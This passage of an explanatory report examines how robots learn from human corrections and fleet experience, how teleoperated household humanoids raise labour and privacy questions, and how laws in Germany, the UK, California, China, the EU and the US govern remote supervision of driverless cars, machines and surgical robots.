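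Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of training, each with 600 runs by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. Output per hour fell after the first round but ended at about twice its original level. If the corrected runs had the same ten-minute limit as the tests, each round needed up to 60 hours of expert supervision. The robot also often folded a T-shirt with its collar face down, a narrower problem that needed no human corrections. After two rounds of 600 practice runs, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

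Several 2026 systems build on this work. In *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust its movements. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times faster.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 16 robots that restocked groceries, made tea and cocktails, and packed shoes. The average score was 0.76 after learning from demonstrations and 0.88 after learning from stored successes and failures. After four more hours of practice with occasional corrections, or about 60 robot-hours, the score reached 0.95. Human-gated DAgger reached 0.85. The paper calls the final score a 95% success rate, which is too generous because half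 the tasks gave credit for partial completion.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used up to 96 robots. Average success on five tasks rose from 36.3% after demonstrations to 81.0% after human corrections. The robots then practised without further corrections. Whenever one failed, the software took a clip of up to three seconds from just before the failure, searched the fleet's successful runs for similar moments, and trained the shared model more heavily on those. Average success rose to 97.3%.

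People teleoperating the same robots succeeded about 81% of the time, so corrections had brought the robots to roughly the human level. The robots improved further by learning from their own successes. The match with human teleoperators could be a coincidence, since the two success rates differed on individual tasks. But on two of the hardest tasks, the results of learning from corrections also stopped improving as the fleet grew, and on a third they got worse. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to monitor so many robots.

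The robots still needed people after the corrections ended. Operators judged whether each run had succeeded and put everything back for the next one. On the day all 96 robots worked, they had to do this for the 9,834 runs the fleet completed in just under seven hours.

### Why the last failures take longest to fix

In one of the fleet's tasks, a robot packed a phone and its accessories into a box. A run typically took 3.2 minutes. If *d* is the length of a run and *f* is the share of runs that fail, the working time per failure is

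*d*/*f*.

At first 20.8% of runs failed, or about one failure every 15 minutes. By the end 1.7% failed, so a robot would work for more than three hours between failures. Collecting 100 failures to learn from would take about 26 robot-hours at the start and about 320 at the end. If 100 failures are enough to halve the failure rate, each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

The remaining failures are also likely to have many causes. If there were 20 equally common causes, each would cause a failure about once every 64 robot-hours. A large fleet helps, because 96 robots together would still produce a failure every two minutes. It helps less with a failure specific to one kitchen, which the other robots never encounter.

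Engineers can produce some failures on purpose. Amin and colleagues started every run with the T-shirt in a position that often led to the collar mistake. But they could do that only because they had already seen the mistake.

It also becomes harder to tell whether the robot is improving. The phone-packing robot succeeded in 118 of 120 test runs, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. Another round of training could halve that rate, and a test of the same size might not show it.

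### What the humanoids do by themselves

Household humanoids are a hard test of this approach because every home is different. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that the robot would not be fully autonomous at first and that operators would control it. By late October it was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

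When 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it promised that NEO would do simple jobs on its own, such as opening doors, and that owners could book a remote operator for chores it had not learned. In a Wall Street Journal test that month, an operator controlled the robot throughout the chores, and loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes.

This approach suits factories better than homes because a factory robot repeats the same job thousands of times, while a home robot might face a particular tangle of laundry only once. Figure says its humanoids loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in South Carolina for more than 1,250 hours in 2025. Each repetition gave the company another chance to find and remove the same few faults.

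Demonstrations often hide who is in control. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests, and it emerged afterwards that people had been helping them remotely. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked the labels on ten robot videos in late October. Three videos, all by Figure, were labelled autonomous, and one by AgiBot was partly labelled. Five by Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH had no label, and Token Runner could not check the tenth, by 1X. The sample is small, and the labels are only the makers' own claims.

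A video of a humanoid folding a towel is good evidence of what its hands and motors can do, even if a person is controlling it, but it is evidence about the software only if the robot is working without human control.

### A remote worker in the kitchen

An operator needs live video of the kitchen to load a dishwasher remotely. The video may also show a child, a bank letter or medicine on the counter. If the company trains its robots on the session, it may keep the recording for years, and other employees may see it.

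This can go wrong even with a robot that nobody steers. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures inside homes, and contract workers hired to label the pictures posted some on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in 2022. The testers had agreed to share data, but they probably didn't expect strangers to publish it.

1X says owners approve each remote session, can mark areas as off limits, and can have people blurred in the operator's picture. Approval is probably the most useful protection, because the owner can put away private letters before the session starts. Blurring hides faces but not the rest of the room, and an operator working near a toddler needs to see exactly where the toddler is.

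Better autonomy improves privacy when the robot works unwatched and asks for help, because the operator then sees the kitchen for a minute instead of an hour. If an operator has to watch all the time in case something goes wrong, a robot that needs steering for only 4% of the time still exposes the home the whole time.

Deleting a household's data later is difficult too. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulated a delivery robot that learned from several users, with and without one of them. Without that user, the robot learned different behaviour, so the others corrected it for somewhat different reasons. The effect was small, but it means a company could erase one family's recordings and still have traces of their influence in other users' corrections.

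### Does teleoperation pay for its own replacement?

Companies that sell partly teleoperated robots argue that customers help to pay for the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the process as a flywheel, in which working robots generate experience that improves a shared model, and the better model makes it possible to deploy more robots. Their results support the first rounds of this cycle. There is also some evidence from paid work. In Seoul, Baemin's delivery robots now need about an eighth as many interventions per delivery as at launch, although better maps and ordinary engineering may explain much of the drop.

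Nikita Rudin, the head of the robotics company Flexion, disagrees. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (2026), he argues that the industry has a data problem that it presents as a labour solution. Language models could learn from existing text, but somebody has to produce every robot demonstration. Rudin estimates that teleoperation datasets are less than a hundred-thousandth the size of those used to train language and vision models. He thinks the need for data grows faster than the workforce can, because each new door handle or package requires another demonstration.

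Rudin also thinks the data are poor, because operators can't feel what they touch and tend to move slowly and overcorrect. Much of the work goes to people in lower-wage economies. He argues that if a robot needs more human input for every new situation, those people might as well do the job directly. He wants robots to learn by trial and error in simulation, where practice costs little and nothing breaks. Flexion sells that approach, but a caption in the article describes Flexion's own humanoid as "trained in part with teleoperation".

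The newer experiments partly support this, in that trial and error took robots beyond what corrections had taught them. But the robots could practise in the real world, within hours or days, because demonstrations and corrections had already given them a reasonable starting point. Clumsy teachers also don't necessarily produce clumsy robots, since the robots ended up better than human teleoperators on all five of the fleet's tasks.

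Rudin's point about hidden labour is harder to answer. If a remote operator costs $15 an hour, NEO's $499 monthly fee would pay for about 33 hours of the operator's time, or roughly an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. Those 33 hours would cover only 33 hours of chores if the operator had to watch the robot whenever it worked, but more than 800 if the operator steered for 4% of its working time and didn't have to watch in between.

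The labour saved therefore depends on how rarely a robot needs help and whether it can tell when it does. Some researchers are trying to automate the decision to intervene. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second program learns when to interrupt the robot and what correction to make, while a person stays available for safety.

Rudin asks companies for data showing that their dependence on people falls over time. For a household robot, the most useful figure would be the hours operators spend watching and steering it per hour of chores, in homes where it has never worked. In the fleet experiment, the robots tested had taken no part in the training, but the tasks were the ones practised in training. Amin and colleagues came closer to the household measure when their robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, but that was one home and one kind of chore.

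## What human supervision does the law require?

A company can often decide how closely people watch its robots. But lawmakers have begun to set conditions for robots on public roads, and the European Union (EU) will soon do the same for machines that move around workplaces. Some rules describe the supervisor and the equipment in detail, while others specify a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. The table gives the main requirements as of December 2026, with a dash where a rule sets no general time limit.

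| Rules | Who supervises | Qualifications | How fast | Power to stop the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, remote driving (trial until November 2030) | One remote driver per vehicle | Age 21, licence held for three years, training | 0.2 s for picture and command together | Brakes and an emergency stop |
| Germany, driverless cars (in force) | Technical supervisor | Engineering or technician's qualification, training, licence | Promptly | Can deactivate the car, which then stops safely |
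| UK, driverless cars (full scheme planned for 2027) | Licensed company | Good repute, sound finances, competence | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| California (adopted April 2026) | Remote driver or assistant | Licensing and training standards | 30 s to answer emergency crews | Can immobilise the car |
| China, driverless taxis (trial guidelines) | One remote operator per three cars | Transport worker's qualification | – | Can take over in an emergency |
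| EU Machinery Regulation (from January 2027) | Supervisor | Not specified | – | Can stop the machine or send it to a safe position |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (delayed) | Person chosen by the user organisation | Competence, training, authority | – | Stop button or equivalent |
| US surgical robots (in force) | Surgeon | Set by hospitals and state boards | – | Depends on the device |

### Germany's two kinds of supervisor

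Germany has separate rules for remote driving and driverless cars. Remote driving falls under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The regulation took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver, may control only one vehicle at a time and must work from a fixed station in Germany.

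Drivers take a breath test for alcohol before work, and the station continuously checks that they are present and attentive. If a driver's attention lapses, the station gives a warning. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

The ordinance also limits delay. The time from camera to screen, plus the time a command takes to reach the vehicle's motors, may not exceed 0.2 seconds without extra precautions. This is a round-trip limit, and stricter than the 300 milliseconds Neumeier recommended. If the delay is longer, the driver has to slow down until the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds:

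new speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay.

At 80 km/h, the maximum for remote driving, a delay of 0.25 seconds means the vehicle must slow to 64 km/h. If the delay persists, the same calculation applied to 64 km/h gives 51 km/h, so a permanently slow link would bring the vehicle almost to a halt.

The 0.2-second limit covers only the time until the command reaches the steering motor. Provost and colleagues found that the motor caused most of a delay of more than 750 milliseconds. A vehicle like theirs could meet the limit and still steer late, unless the safety assessment that the ordinance also requires caught the problem.

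Driverless cars in Germany fall under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026. It requires a technical supervisor, who doesn't steer the car or watch it continuously. If the car can't continue, it stops safely, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data for judging it. The supervisor can then approve the manoeuvre, which makes this level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The car must not perform any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has ordered it.

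That is better than the exchange that went wrong in Austin, because the supervisor approves a specific movement and can tell what the car will do next. But if the car has interpreted the situation incorrectly, its own check has the same weakness as Waymo's.

The supervisor needs a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as automotive or electrical engineering. Helpers need only three years' experience in transport or the motor industry, but they must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. The yearly test seems more useful than the degree. The rules require the supervisor to find out why a car stopped before it may continue. Engineering knowledge helps with that, but it's little help in judging whether a bus is loading children.

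Remote drivers and technical supervisors face different legal risks. German law presumes that a driver was at fault in a crash unless the driver proves otherwise, and this should apply to remote drivers too. A technical supervisor is liable only for neglecting a duty, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). The vehicle's keeper is liable in almost every case, so victims can get compensation without finding an individual to blame. That should reduce the pressure to make the supervisor a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the system's failures.

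These rules have had little practical testing. By May 2026, manufacturers had not introduced Level 3 or Level 4 systems in Germany in significant numbers.

### Rules for companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main duty on a company. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A robotaxi that relied on somebody ready to grab the controls would fail this test, which is consistent with the evidence that people do that job badly. On journeys with no responsible person on board, a licensed operator has to detect problems and respond to them. The Act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves much of the detail to regulations. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

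California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates remote staff more directly. The industry objected to its draft definitions of a remote driver and a remote assistant, so the DMV aligned them with J3016, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff. Companies must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. They must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

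The DMV can now enforce its rules in smaller steps. Before April 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it did to two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV can now also cut a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a person in the car. The legal blog Inside Global Tech reports that police officers have been able to issue notices to companies for traffic violations since July.

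The US federal government has no binding standard for remote assistants. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads the safety regulator NHTSA, described plans for rules on "behavioral competencies", with tests from which manufacturers could know for certain whether a vehicle passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. If the tests cover only the software, they could miss failures like the one in Austin, where a person gave the wrong answer.

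That month the Department of Transportation also urged companies to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. It called a car that can't interact safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Morrison pointed out that crews don't bring extra people to drive such cars away.

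A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require standard emergency procedures, a 24-hour hotline and a way for officials to close an area to driverless cars electronically. Waymo supports the bill and already does many of these things, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). An earlier Mullin bill would require companies to report sudden stops and blocked emergency crews.

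A District of Columbia bill, revised in November 2026, would let the city's taxi regulator set the number of vehicles per remote operator, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. The city's transport department could order a company to stop immediately if its cars posed an imminent threat. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, considers paid service unlikely before 2028 even if the council passes the bill this year.

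Chinese guidelines already set a ratio of one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. They generally require a safety operator inside an automated taxi, and a company needs the city government's consent to use a remote one instead. At one operator for every three cars, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February instead of about 70. Pony.ai has reported far more cars per assistant than the Chinese ratio, so cities may allow exceptions.

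### Machines at work and in surgery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as warehouse trucks. If such a machine needs supervision, the manufacturer must build in a remote link that alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations. The supervisor may use the link only to stop the machine, restart it or send it to a safe position, and must be able to see the area directly or through cameras while doing so. The machine must not run unless the link is active.

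The supervisor must also get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, which is difficult because a camera leaves out so much. The regulation sets no ratio of supervisors to machines, so one person could supervise a whole warehouse if the displays were good enough.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Designers have to make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it safely. They must also help people stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system has to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority.

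These duties were to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 14 largely doesn't apply to cars because the EU regulates them under vehicle law. A system could satisfy much of the article and still not give its overseer enough time to act.

Medical regulators set no general limit on how autonomous a surgical robot may be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each device for the use its maker proposes, and leaves surgeons' qualifications to hospitals and state licensing boards. Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86% only assisted a surgeon who stayed in control, and 6% could plan part of a procedure for the surgeon to approve.

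The duty to supervise therefore comes mainly from the device's approved use. A company can't market a robot for operating alone if the FDA has cleared it only for use under a surgeon's control. To market it for the new use, the company would need far more evidence than experiments on eight pig gallbladders.

### Ratios or results?

A fixed ratio is easy to check, because an inspector can count the people in the control room and the vehicles on the road. For remote driving, Germany's limit of one vehicle per person is right, since the driver has to steer continuously.

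For remote assistance, the right number of cars per operator depends on how often the cars need help. The operator in the fan-out example can look after 20 cars on an ordinary day, but only four if a blackout makes each car need 30 seconds of help every two minutes. A legal limit of 20 would be far too high during the blackout, while a limit of three would waste most of the operator's time on an ordinary day. A fixed ratio also gives a company less reason to improve its software, because the company can't reduce its staff when its cars need less help.

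An outcome standard could instead limit how long a stopped car waits for an answer. Companies would need more staff during a blackout and could use fewer as their software improved. But to enforce this, a regulator would need a record of every request and answer, and all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles need help.

California's new data will fill only part of this gap. The state used to collect reports of disengagements, in which a test vehicle's automated mode switches off. The DMV dropped these reports after companies complained about having to include many routine cases unrelated to safety. It now collects reports of immobilisations, but a stopped car counts only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. In most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco blackout, the car eventually drove on by itself, so the stop would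 not count however long the car had waited for an answer.

The industry argues that detailed rules can require work that is no longer needed. Germany requires a full inspection of each driverless car every 90 days and a test drive before each day's operation. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls the fixed interval disproportionate because the cars continuously diagnose their own faults. Bitkom wants the duties to depend on risk. The rules, as amended in May, still contain both requirements.

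Waymo's experience is a better argument for flexibility. Soon after the blackout, the company reduced its cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights, which it could not have done if a law had required them.

Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) counters that companies now decide what is safe, and that delay and operators' qualifications vary widely among them. Markey wants federal standards for both, and for operators' location and reporting. The case is strongest for reporting, because regulators can't judge companies by results that the companies keep secret. It is weaker for a strict limit on delay for remote assistants, who take several seconds to answer anyway. Advocates can also reply to Bitkom that some outside inspections should remain, because a car's self-diagnosis finds only the faults its engineers designed it to find.

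A reasonable compromise would be to limit waiting times and apply a fixed ratio to any company that doesn't supply the records. The District of Columbia's bill would suit this approach, because it lets a regulator adjust the ratio without a new law. The limit should apply on the worst days as well as on average, since one bad evening would barely change a yearly average.

Regulators can check some results without a company's help. A city's dispatchers have their own phone records, so they can tell whether a robotaxi company answered within the 30 seconds California allows. But a company could answer promptly and then put the caller on hold, as Waymo did during the blackout. Measuring the time until the car is out of the way would be better.
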